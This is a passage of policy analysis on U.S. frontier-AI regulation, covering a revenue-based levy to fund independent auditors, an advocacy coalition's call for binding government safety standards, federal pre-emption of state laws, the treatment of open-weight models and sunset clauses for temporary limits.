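A levy could pay for the audits without giving developers control over the auditors if Congress charged 0.1 percent of revenue above $500 million and gave the money to an agency that chose the auditors. A firm with revenue of $510 million would pay $10,000 a year, so the levy would also remove the sudden jump in cost at the threshold. Anthropic would pay $67.5 million a year at its third-quarter pace, enough to employ nearly 170 evaluators at $400,000 each. A developer that wanted only relief from the race could accept this, since its rivals would face the same limits and even $67.5 million is small compared with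 its other costs. A developer that hoped to burden smaller rivals would prefer a flat fee.

In September 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations asked Senate leaders to have the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and a federal law that allowed states to go further. The companies already had a voluntary system of evaluators, but the groups argued that it would cover only what the companies allowed.

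Pre-emption is weaker evidence of the exclusion motive than the other choices are. A single national rule can also help small companies, which have fewer lawyers to follow fifty different state rules. But the California and New York laws already spare most small companies, so replacing them would save money mainly for the largest developers. A company that wants its rivals restrained does not need to remove a stricter state law that binds them all, though it may still object to a state rule that is expensive and does nothing for safety.

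Open models are harder to regulate fairly. Amodei said in August that the rules should allow open-weight models but cover the dangers specific to them, according to Kahn. Safety campaigners worry that people can download a model and remove its safeguards. Applying the same tests to open and closed models of similar ability would address this concern, though an open model might need a larger safety margin because nobody can withdraw it. Banning all open releases would go much further and push many businesses towards paid models. Olson reports that some American companies use Chinese open models to save money and protect themselves from potential competition by the frontier developers, so they would resist a ban.

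An expiry date would fit Amodei's argument, since he said that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. Developers might stockpile computers during a temporary limit and race again once it ended, so Congress would have to decide on a renewal well in advance. The cigarette law of 1965 shows that a deadline can force a decision, because the FCC and the FTC gained their leverage in 1969 when the law's four-year limit on regulators ended.
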